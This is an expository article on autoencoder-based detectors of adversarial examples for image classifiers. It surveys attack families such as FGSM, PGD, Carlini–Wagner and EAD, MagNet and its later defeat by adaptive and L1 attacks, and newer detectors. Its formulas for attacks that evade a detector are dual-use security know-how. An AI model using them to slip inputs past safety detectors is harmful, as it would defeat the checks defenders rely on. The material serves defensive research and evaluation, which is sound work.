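# Adversarial autoencoders as detectors of adversarial examples

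## What is being detected, and what counts as an adversarial autoencoder

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the classifier return the wrong label. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction almost at will. The altered images often fooled other networks too, even ones trained on different pictures. Researchers call this transferability. It matters for security because an attacker can build an adversarial example on their own model and then use it against a model whose internals they have never seen.

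One response is to harden the classifier so that it labels the altered image correctly. Another is to put a detector in front of the classifier to flag suspicious inputs. The protected classifier is the model that the detector guards, usually without changing it. In their survey of detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) argue that detection can help even when the classifier has been hardened. Many detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Most experiments in this field use MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

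### Small changes and how to measure them

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the protected classifier assigns to an image $x$. In the notation of Aldahdooh and colleagues, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$\|x'-x\| < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

The difference $\delta = x' - x$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is its maximum allowed size. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compare the new label with the true label instead of the classifier's original prediction, so an attack on a classifier with 80% accuracy can succeed on one image in five with no perturbation. The core of the definition has stayed the same for more than a decade, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*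 (2026) still requires a very small distance between $x$ and $x'$.

Whether a perturbation is "small" depends on the measure. Four measures are common, all written $L_p$, and they can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. The table compares a slight change to every pixel of an MNIST-sized image with a change to a single pixel. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Measure | What it computes | All 784 pixels changed by 0.1 | One pixel changed from black to white |
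|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | Number of changed pixels | 784 | 1 |
| $L_1$ | Sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 |
| $L_2$ | Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 2.8 | 1 |
| $L_\infty$ | Largest change to any one pixel | 0.1 | 1 |

The haze is the smaller change under $L_\infty$ but the larger one under the other measures. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ limit therefore tends to produce a different kind of picture from one with an $L_1$ limit, and a detector that has learned to spot one kind may miss the other. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the measures matches human perception perfectly. For example, a photograph rotated by a few degrees looks the same to a person, but most of its pixel values change, some by a lot.

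### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a perturbation measure or a search method. Most attacks start from the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image, which shows how fast the loss would grow if any one pixel became slightly brighter.

Single-step attacks use this gradient once. The standard one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined as

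$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $y$ the correct label. Each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The authors' explanation for why this works is arithmetic. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the tiny changes all push the same way and add up to $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels although no pixel has moved by more than $\epsilon$. In their 2014 experiments, a network of a then-current type misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits at $\epsilon = 0.25$, and a convolutional relative got 87.15% wrong on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. FGSM leaves a rigid texture, since almost every pixel changes by the same amount. A detector that trains on FGSM alone may learn that texture and little else.

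Iterative gradient attacks take many smaller steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a step size $\alpha$ below $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, adds a projection $\Pi$ that pulls the image back inside the set $S$ of allowed perturbations after each step:

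$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

PGD usually starts at a random point within the allowed set, and the attacker can restart it many times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack with access only to gradients would find inputs with much higher loss. The conjecture concerns only the classifier's loss, not how easily a detector can spot the inputs, and plain PGD ignores the detector's score. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), an early survey, describes a version of PGD with momentum, where each step keeps part of the direction of the previous steps. Auto-PGD also adjusts its step size as it runs.

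DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that flips the label, rather than the most damaging change within a fixed limit. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the image, so the boundary between two classes is flat. For a two-class linear classifier with score $w^\top x + b$, the shortest step to the boundary is $-\frac{w^\top x + b}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$. Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool takes the step, computes a new linear approximation and repeats until the label changes. It is untargeted and measures distance in $L_2$.

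The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) solves an optimisation problem: minimise

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\, g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

Here $Z$ holds the classifier's raw class scores before it converts them to probabilities, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The term $g$ stays positive as long as some other class outscores $t$. A binary search finds a small constant $c$ for which the attack still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner built versions for $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, and all three succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ matters most for detection. At $\kappa = 0$ the search can stop just across the class boundary, whereas with a larger $\kappa$ it tries to make $t$ outscore every other class by $\kappa$.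 Aldahdooh and colleagues list the high-confidence setting as a separate attack that researchers use to fool detectors. A detection rate "against CW" therefore means little without the value of $\kappa$.

Sparse attacks concentrate the change in few pixels. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which works under $L_0$, ranks pixels by their effect on the target class and changes the most influential ones until the label flips or it reaches a limit. The usual $L_1$ attack is the elastic-net attack of *EAD* (2017). It minimises $c\, g(x') + \|x'-x\|_2^2 + \beta \|x'-x\|_1$, in the form given by *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), and becomes the $L_2$ version of CW when $\beta = 0$. EAD has two variants, which keep the successful candidate with either the lowest elastic-net loss or the lowest $L_1$ distance.

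Tramèr and Boneh (2019) introduced the other $L_1$ attack, SLIDE, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* after finding ordinary PGD inefficient under $L_1$. At each step SLIDE keeps only the gradient entries above a chosen percentile, changes the corresponding pixels, and projects the result back to the allowed $L_1$ size. Its strength depends on that percentile. *Mind the box* (2021) tested five settings on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that the default worked best on most but not all of them. A newer attack that adapts its own sparsity, $L_1$-APGD, beat the best of the five settings on 11 of the 12 classifiers. A good result against default SLIDE may therefore overstate the robustness of a detector or classifier.

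Query-based attacks submit images to the classifier and use its outputs, without access to its gradients. ZOO nudges pixel values up and down and estimates the gradient from the change in the class probabilities. The Square Attack adds square patches at random positions and searches for those that reduce the correct class's lead over the others. The boundary attack can work from the label alone. It starts with a heavily distorted image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. HopSkipJump also works at the decision boundary, but estimates the gradient's direction to guide its search.

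Spatial attacks search for the rotation and shift of the image that raise the loss most. They add no noise, and the result can look like an ordinary photograph taken at a slight tilt, with few odd textures for a detector to pick up.

These families overlap. EAD is an $L_1$ attack whose method is close to CW's, and SLIDE is an $L_1$ attack whose method is close to PGD's. A detector that trains on CW and then catches EAD has therefore generalised less than the two names suggest. The differences in measure still matter, though. Tramèr and Boneh treat each perturbation type as its own set of allowed changes and prove, for a simple two-class problem, that no classifier can average less than 50% error over a suitable $L_\infty$ set and a suitable $L_1$ set, which is no better than a constant guess. On real images the conflict was milder, and classifiers trained against several types at once usually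 had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than classifiers trained against each type alone. They also built attacks that mix types, such as $L_\infty$ noise with a small rotation, and found that a mixture can be stronger than either type alone. These results are about classifiers, and a detector faces a different task, but they are a reason to doubt that a detector that covers one family will also cover another.

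### Encoder, latent code, decoder

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $E$ maps an image to a latent code $z = E(x)$, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the image, and the decoder $D$ maps the code back to an image $\hat{x} = D(z)$. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction error small on average over $N$ training images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - D(E(x_i))\|_2^2.$$

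The code is short so that the network cannot simply copy its input. Seldon's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, a documentation page for the software company's Alibi Detect library, describes an example network whose encoder reduces a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, to a code of 40. Forty numbers cannot represent arbitrary pixel patterns, so the autoencoder has to rely on what clean images have in common, such as edges, smooth regions and typical shapes.

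If an attack adds structure that clean images lack, the autoencoder should fail to reproduce it, and that failure should be detectable. This argument assumes that adversarial examples lie off the "manifold" of natural inputs, the thin region of pixel space that real pictures occupy. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one explanation of why attacks work. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly wrote that classifiers do well on natural data but fail at points that are improbable under the data distribution. Spatial attacks fit the assumption badly, since a slightly tilted photograph is still a natural photograph.

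Two difficulties arise even where the premise holds. First, the perturbation is small by design, so it can add only a little to the error. If the autoencoder removes it completely, and it is uncorrelated with the autoencoder's ordinary errors, a change of 0.03 in every pixel adds 0.0009 to the mean squared error. That is easily less than the natural difference between a plain image and a cluttered one. Second, autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unusual inputs very well. A linear autoencoder, for example, projects its input onto a flat surface through the training data, so it exactly reproduces any point on that surface, however far the point lies from any training image. Many designs therefore use other measures besides pixel error, such as the difference between the protected classifier's outputs on the image and on the reconstruction.

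### Three uses of one name

"Adversarial autoencoder" has more than one meaning. In work on generative models, it is an autoencoder trained against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the autoencoder's latent codes from random samples of a chosen distribution. The design was originally intended to make the codes follow that distribution. "Adversarial" here refers to the competition between the two networks, and training does not require attacked images.

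In security research, "adversarial autoencoder" can also mean an autoencoder whose training data includes attacked images. It may learn to restore the clean original, or it may have a detection-oriented objective, a loss that rewards separating clean from attacked inputs as well as accurate reconstruction. "Adversarial training" is similarly ambiguous. In their glossary, Wiyatno and colleagues define it as training on adversarial examples and warn that it means something else for generative adversarial networks, the source of the discriminator idea.

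Seldon's "adversarial AE" fits neither description. It has no discriminator and trains only on normal instances, with the classifier's weights frozen and no knowledge of any attack. It is named for its job, detecting adversarial examples, and its training loss compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. Comparing results for "adversarial autoencoders" therefore requires knowing what each one trained on. A score on PGD measures detection of a familiar attack if the detector trained on PGD images, but of an unseen attack if it trained only on clean ones.

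### Thresholds and false alarms

Every detector computes a detection score $s(x)$ for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags. For the detection rate, Aldahdooh and colleagues count only adversarial examples that fool the classifier. Including failed attempts gives a different measure, which could be higher or lower.

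Setting $\tau$ usually requires only clean images, with no attacks. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the scores for a batch of clean images, about 5% of similar clean images will exceed it. Seldon uses 95% in its example and recommends a figure somewhat below 100% even for purely normal data, partly because the classifier may have mislabelled some of those images. Fixing the false-positive rate this way makes detection rates comparable, and results are often reported as "detection rate at 5% false positives".

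Many papers instead report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a given false-positive rate. A detector that scores 90% of attacked inputs above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image has an AUROC of 0.9, and it can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. A detector that gives every attacked input the same score, above 90% of clean images and below the other 10%, also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches no attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

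Neither kind of figure reveals how many alarms will be real, because that depends on how common attacks are. Take a detector with a 95% detection rate and 5% false positives, and suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean inputs, which makes 4,995 false alarms. The share of real attacks among the alarms is

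$$\frac{95}{95 + 4995} \approx 1.9\%.$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a human has to review each one, the detector is close to useless at these rates. In Seldon's procedure, the classifier labels the reconstruction of a flagged image instead of rejecting the image, so a false alarm only occasionally leads to a wrong label. Experiments that test on equal numbers of clean and attacked images hide the problem, and their precision figures do not apply to ordinary traffic.

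### What the attacker knows

A detector gives the attacker a second model to fool, so a description of the attack has to state what the attacker knows about both the classifier and the detector. In the sense most useful for detection, a grey-box attacker knows the protected classifier but not the detector, while a white-box attacker knows both. By this definition, standard FGSM, PGD and CW attacks run against the classifier alone are grey-box, even though they use the classifier's full gradients.

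Papers define these terms differently. For Aldahdooh and colleagues, a "gray box" attacker knows the classifier's training data but not its architecture, and attacks a substitute model hoping that the result transfers. They rate knowledge of the detector separately. An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware of the detection technique, one with limited knowledge knows the detector's type and the features it uses but has to estimate the rest, and one with perfect knowledge has its architecture, training data and outputs. Their white-box attack with zero knowledge of the detector is a grey-box attack in the sense above. Carlini and Wagner also use "white-box" for full access to the classifier, but the defence they studied had no separate detector. A claim that a detector "withstands white-box attacks" may therefore mean only that the attacker did not take the detector into account.

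An adaptive attack does take it into account: its design aims to fool the classifier and the detector together. A simple version extends the CW objective with a penalty for being caught,

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c\, g(x+\delta) + d\, \max(s(x+\delta) - \tau,\, 0),$$

where the constant $d$ sets the weight of the penalty, which vanishes once the detection score falls to the threshold or below. White-box access makes such an attack easier, because an autoencoder is itself a neural network and usually has gradients to follow. Access alone does not make an attack adaptive, however. An experimenter can hold every weight of the detector and still run unmodified PGD on the classifier. Conversely, an attacker with limited knowledge can train a stand-in detector, attack that, and rely on transferability for the rest.

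## MagNet: an autoencoder trained only on clean images

Meng and Chen (2017) trained *MagNet* only on clean images and left the protected classifier unchanged, and they argued that it should therefore work across attacks. They wanted to avoid the problems of an earlier detector, which flagged many clean images when trained on slightly perturbed ones and missed slight perturbations when trained on heavily perturbed ones. Researchers still use MagNet as a baseline in 2026, although by 2018 two other groups had got most or all of their adversarial examples past it. One of those groups used an attack that took no account of the defence.

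### Detectors and reformer

Meng and Chen give two reasons why a classifier mislabels an adversarial example. The image may lie far from the manifold of clean images, where no label is right but the classifier has to give one anyway. Or it may lie close to the manifold, where the classifier generalises poorly in some spots. MagNet handles the first case with detectors that reject images that seem far from the manifold, and the second with a "reformer" that moves the remaining images back towards it.

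An incoming image goes to every detector, and MagNet rejects it if any detection score exceeds its threshold. Otherwise an autoencoder, called the reformer, reconstructs the image, and the protected classifier labels the reconstruction. The reformer therefore slightly changes every image that passes the detectors, whether it is clean or an attack. Seldon's procedure, by contrast, relabels only the images that it flags.

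The autoencoders minimise the mean squared error between clean images and their reconstructions. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen also added weak Gaussian noise to the training inputs and had the autoencoder recover the clean image. This step uses no attacks, but it teaches the network to remove small random changes.

These networks are tiny, and most of them do not compress the image. One of the two MNIST autoencoders halves the image's width and height and keeps three channels, so it represents 784 pixels with 588 numbers. The other keeps the full width and height, so its middle layers hold 2,352 numbers, three times as many as the input. The CIFAR-10 autoencoders don't shrink the image either. A network that doesn't shrink the image could come close to copying its input, including any perturbation, and only its small number of filters and the noise added during training make this harder.

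The error detectors use the reconstruction error as their detection score,

$$s_p(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_p, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2.$$

The $L_1$ version adds up small differences across the whole image, while the $L_2$ version gives more weight to large differences at a few pixels.

If the perturbation is very small, neither version rises much. MagNet's divergence detectors therefore use the protected classifier. They compare its class probabilities $P$ for the image with its class probabilities $Q$ for the reconstruction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

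$$s_{\mathrm{JS}}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}.$$

The score is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when no class has a nonzero probability in both. Reconstruction should barely change the classifier's output for a clean image. An adversarial example's label depends on a finely tuned perturbation, so a slight alteration can change its class probabilities a lot. MagNet uses this difference only for scoring, whereas Seldon's autoencoder is also trained on it.

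Class probabilities have a practical drawback here. When one class has a much higher raw score than the others, its probability is so close to 1 that large changes in the raw scores barely show. Meng and Chen therefore divide the raw scores $Z$ by a temperature $T$ above 1 before converting them:

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(Z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(Z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose one of two classes leads by 20 points on the original image but only by 5 on the reconstruction. At $T = 1$ its probability is above 0.99 for both images, and the divergence is 0.002. At $T = 10$ the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.62, and the divergence is 0.046, about twenty times larger. The scores of clean images can rise with temperature too, so a higher temperature isn't always better. In tests on CIFAR-10, the detector caught more of the low-confidence CW examples at a low temperature and more of the high-confidence ones at a high temperature.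 MagNet runs one detector at $T = 10$ and another at $T = 40$.

Meng and Chen set all the thresholds on clean validation images. On MNIST, they allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1% for each error detector. On CIFAR-10, they allowed 0.5% for the error detector and 1% for the divergence detectors. They left the divergence detectors out of the MNIST system because the error detectors and the reformer already stopped nearly all the attacks they tried.

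### The 2017 results

MagNet reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The share of clean CIFAR-10 images that get a wrong label or a rejection therefore rose from 9.4% to 13.2%, a loss Meng and Chen call small. If the false-positive rates held on the test set, the detectors account for at most 2.5 points of the CIFAR-10 drop, and the reformer must cause the rest by changing the labels of clean images.

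The main experiments used only untargeted attacks in a grey-box setting, which Meng and Chen call "blackbox". The table gives accuracy on the attacked images with and without MagNet. With MagNet, a decision counts as correct if a detector rejects the image or the classifier labels the reconstruction correctly.

| Attack | MNIST $\epsilon$ | No defence | MagNet | CIFAR-10 $\epsilon$ | No defence | MagNet |
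|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $L_\infty$ | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, $L_\infty$ | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100.0% | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterative, $L_\infty$ | 0.005 | 95.2% | 100.0% | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative, $L_\infty$ | 0.010 | 72.0% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative, $L_2$ | 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative, $L_2$ | 1.0 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
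| DeepFool, $L_\infty$ | – | 19.1% | 99.4% | – | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| CW, $L_2$ | – | 0.0% | 99.5% | – | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| CW, $L_\infty$ | – | 0.0% | 99.8% | – | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| CW, $L_0$ | – | 0.0% | 92.0% | – | 0.0% | 77.5% |

Several of the perfect scores on MNIST reflect weak attacks. At $\epsilon = 0.005$, FGSM fooled the classifier on only about 3% of images, and Goodfellow and colleagues had used a perturbation 50 times larger in 2014. The attacks in the DeepFool and CW rows are much harder tests, and MagNet does well on most of them.

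The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. The undefended classifier was right on 18.4% of the images from the weaker $L_2$ iterative attack, and MagNet raised that to 76.3%. If MagNet kept all the decisions that were already right, 29% of the attacks that had fooled the classifier still got through. MagNet's accuracy fell below 99% on three of the CIFAR-10 iterative attacks, all of which used small perturbations, and under both measures it did better when the perturbation was larger. This is to be expected of a defence that relies partly on reconstruction error, but it means that an attacker who uses smaller perturbations is more likely to succeed.

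Meng and Chen measured the contributions of the detectors and the reformer separately only for the $L_2$ version of CW, varying the confidence $\kappa$ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the reformer accounted for most of the defense's success at low confidence, since reconstruction removes enough of a small perturbation to restore the right label. High-confidence examples remain misclassified after reconstruction more often, but their perturbations are large enough for the detectors to flag. At intermediate confidence, some examples get past both components, so combined accuracy dipped, although it stayed above 80%. On MNIST, it stayed above 99% throughout.

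The 93.7% for CW on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a detection rate, and MagNet's detectors on their own would do worse against the least conspicuous attacks. A later comparison in *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) suggests that they would do much worse. In it, MagNet detected 0.7% of FGSM examples at $\epsilon = 8$ (out of 255 brightness levels) and 3.1% at $\epsilon = 16$, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. At $\epsilon = 8$, MagNet did no better than flagging images at random. Differences in implementation probably explain part of the gap between these figures and the near-perfect FGSM results of 2017, but the 2017 results also include every image that the reformer repaired.

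### Attackers who know the design

Meng and Chen themselves reported that MagNet fails against a white-box attacker. When they used the CW attack on the classifier and the reformer together, every adversarial example succeeded. They were not surprised, because a classifier with MagNet in front of it is another classifier, and adversarial examples for it exist as long as it makes mistakes that a person would not.

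Instead, they aimed to make the examples hard to find, using the same idea as a cipher with a public design and a secret key. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or even each image. The attacker may know the architecture, the training data and the settings, but not the weights or the random choice. Meng and Chen call this a "graybox" attack. The attacker knows considerably more about the defence than in the experiments above.

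Random choice helps only if an example that fools one autoencoder fails on the others. Meng and Chen therefore train $n$ autoencoders jointly, with a term that penalises resemblance:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}_i) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}_i, \bar{x}), \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat{x}_j.$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from autoencoder $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the reconstructions. The loss falls as the reconstructions get closer to the image, and also as they move away from their own average. The strength of this effect is easier to see after a rearrangement. The total squared error of several reconstructions equals $n$ times the squared error of their average plus their spread around that average, so

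$$L(x) = n\,\mathrm{MSE}(x, \bar{x}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}_i, \bar{x}).$$

Ordinary training corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. Meng and Chen used $\alpha = 0.2$, which lowers the weight on the spread from 1 to 0.8, so training still discourages disagreement between the autoencoders. They report no comparison with $\alpha = 0$, so the differences between their autoencoders may come more from random initialisation than from the penalty.

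The MagNet paper tested eight such autoencoders on CIFAR-10 against the CW attack at $\kappa = 0$. Accuracy was between 0% and 0.1% when the attacker had targeted the same autoencoder that the defender used, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when the two differed. When the defender chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 80%. This is close to the expected value, since the attacker has a one-in-eight chance of targeting the right autoencoder and $\frac{7}{8} \times 92.5\% \approx 81\%$.

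Meng and Chen removed the detectors for this test and left only the reformer, because CW as published attacks a single network. Restoring the detectors could have raised MagNet's score. But the attack was also mild, because it targeted one autoencoder at a time and, with $\kappa = 0$, an adversarial example has little margin to survive a change of autoencoder.

Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017) presented a stronger attack in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The attacker again knew everything about the classifier, and knew MagNet's design but not its weights. The attacker trained copies of MagNet, crafted adversarial examples against both the detectors and the reformer in those copies, and relied on the examples transferring to the original. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, even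 though it was targeted, which is normally harder than the untargeted attacks in Meng and Chen's experiments.

The extra perturbation was modest. The average $L_2$ distance rose from 1.64 for an undefended classifier to 2.25 for MagNet on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 0.45 amounts to about two brightness levels out of 255 for each colour value. The published MagNet code did not cover CIFAR-10, so that result is for a version Carlini and Wagner rebuilt from the description in the MagNet paper. In their own paper, they also defeated two other recent defences with 100% success.

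The attack that succeeded was still CW under $L_2$, which MagNet had largely stopped when the attacker did not take MagNet into account. Although the detectors were trained only on clean images, they still depended on the attacker not trying to keep the detection scores low. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, found a similar weakness in detectors of AI-generated images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone who claims robustness against an attacker with partial knowledge should test with attacks built on a copy of that specific defence, since examples made for an unprotected classifier make the defence look more robust than it is.

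### An $L_1$ attack that ignores the defence

This result leaves open whether clean-only training still covers every attack that does not take the detector into account. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, using EAD, the $L_1$ relative of CW. Their attacker knew the classifier but did not know that MagNet existed. They started from 1,000 correctly classified images in each dataset and counted an attack as successful if the detectors missed it and the classifier mislabelled the reconstruction.

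At its best settings, EAD succeeded on about 90% of the MNIST images and 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, while CW under $L_2$ succeeded on 10% and 52%. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to EAD leaving a pixel alone if changing it would help only a little, and concentrating the perturbation on the pixels that matter most. Another plausible reason is that a convolutional autoencoder removes faint noise more easily than a few strong changes, which can resemble real edges or strokes.

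Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not make it as strong as the original, even with the published training parameters. Its 52% failure rate against CW on CIFAR-10 is far above the rate of less than 20% in the 2017 confidence tests. They also report the best of many confidence settings for each attack, and a real attacker might not know which one to choose. Neither point explains the difference between EAD and CW, because both attacks were tested on the same copy of MagNet and reported at their best settings.

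They then tried to strengthen MagNet, partly by following Meng's suggestions. The table shows EAD's best success rate against each version, so lower figures mean a better defence.

| Version of MagNet | EAD on MNIST | EAD on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| 256 filters per layer instead of 3 | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Divergence detectors added | 55.6% | in the default version |
| Both changes | 66.3% | – |

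Wider autoencoders improved MagNet's results against CW but worsened them against EAD at its best settings, possibly because a network that reconstructs images more faithfully also reproduces more of a concentrated perturbation. Training with absolute error instead of squared error did not solve the problem, so the $L_2$ loss alone does not explain it.

The divergence detectors made the largest difference on MNIST, but they also lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.1% to 97.8%. Meng and Chen had left these detectors out of their MNIST system because the attacks they tested did not require them. MagNet's training used no attacked images, but the results on a particular set of attacks still influenced its design. A detector can come to depend on known attacks through the choice of scores, norms and network size, as well as through its training data.

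The $L_1$ result also goes against Meng and Chen's conjecture that MagNet's success would probably extend to other attacks because it had not trained on any. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledged that they could not rule out that the good results came from the weakness of existing attacks. Training only on clean images avoids a bias towards FGSM or CW, but the autoencoder is still biased towards images it reconstructs badly. An attack whose images it reconstructs well can pass undetected, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

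### Later detectors with the same scores

AEAE, the detector Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps both of MagNet's scores and drops the reformer. It has one small autoencoder, trained on clean images. For each input, it computes the reconstruction error and a "prediction distance" between the classifier's outputs for the image and for the reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_i P_i \log(P_i/Q_i)$. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, it is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 otherwise.

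AEAE passes the two numbers to an isolation forest, an outlier detector that consists of many random trees. Each tree keeps splitting the data at random until every point stands alone. An unusual point needs fewer splits, so it gets a higher score:

$$s(v) = 2^{-\bar{h}(v)/c(n)},$$

where $v$ is the pair of numbers, $\bar{h}(v)$ the average number of splits needed to isolate it, and $c(n)$ a constant that adjusts for the number of points $n$. Liu and colleagues trained 100 trees on the pairs from 400 clean images. Unlike MagNet's separate thresholds, a forest can in principle flag an image whose two scores are each within the normal range but rarely occur together.

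Their scatter plots for CIFAR-10 support using two scores. PGD examples at $\epsilon = 0.1$ could be separated from clean images by reconstruction error but not by prediction distance. CW examples at $\kappa = 1.5$ had ordinary reconstruction errors, but most had unusually large prediction distances. On CIFAR-10, AEAE detected all the FGSM, BIM and PGD examples, 83% of the DeepFool examples and 79% to 85% of the CW examples. On ImageNet, it detected nearly all the FGSM and PGD examples but only 61% of the DeepFool examples, 64% to 66% of the BIM examples and 60% to 84% of the CW examples.

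AEAE's main weakness is false alarms. In the comparison with other detectors, AEAE detected 96% of adversarial images on average and MagNet detected 7%, but AEAE also flagged 10% of clean images, while MagNet flagged 0.8%. Because the thresholds were so different, the two averages don't show which detector better separates adversarial images from clean ones. The problem is worse on ImageNet, where a test used only 50 clean images. The published precision of 78.13% at 100% detection is consistent with 50 true alarms and 14 false ones, which would be a false-positive rate of 28%.

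Liu and colleagues also assumed an attacker who was unaware of the detector. They included no $L_1$ attack and ran CW only up to $\kappa = 1.5$. Lu and colleagues had found MagNet's weakness on CIFAR-10 at confidences between 10 and 20. The AEAE experiments therefore do not show whether AEAE fixes the weaknesses that the re-evaluations had found in MagNet.

*One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification* (Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues, 2025) again separates detection from repair. It uses about 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes and a classifier with 98.8% test accuracy, which FGSM reduced to 25.5%. The detector is an autoencoder trained on clean signs that flags images with large reconstruction errors. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ it had a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 93.9%, but it worked poorly for small perturbations, as the MagNet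 results would suggest.

To catch small perturbations, Martinović and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Changes that are faint in the image grow as they pass through the classifier. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, the feature maps of attacked images already differed from the clean ones by about 81% on average. The feature-map detector caught between 72% and 100% of attacks, depending on $\epsilon$, with a false-positive rate of about 70%. They defend this rate by arguing that a missed attack on a car is more dangerous than an unnecessary fallback to a human driver. But a detector that flagged 70% of all signs at random would catch 70% of attacks, so the 72% result is barely better than chance. The car would also hand over control at about seven in ten clean signs, which would leave it with little autonomy.

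For repair, they switched from clean-only training to an autoencoder that takes attacked images as inputs and learns to output the clean originals. It recovered about 30 percentage points of accuracy against PGD at its best setting and about 10 points against FGSM. They used the same two attacks throughout, so these figures don't show how well it works against other families of attack.

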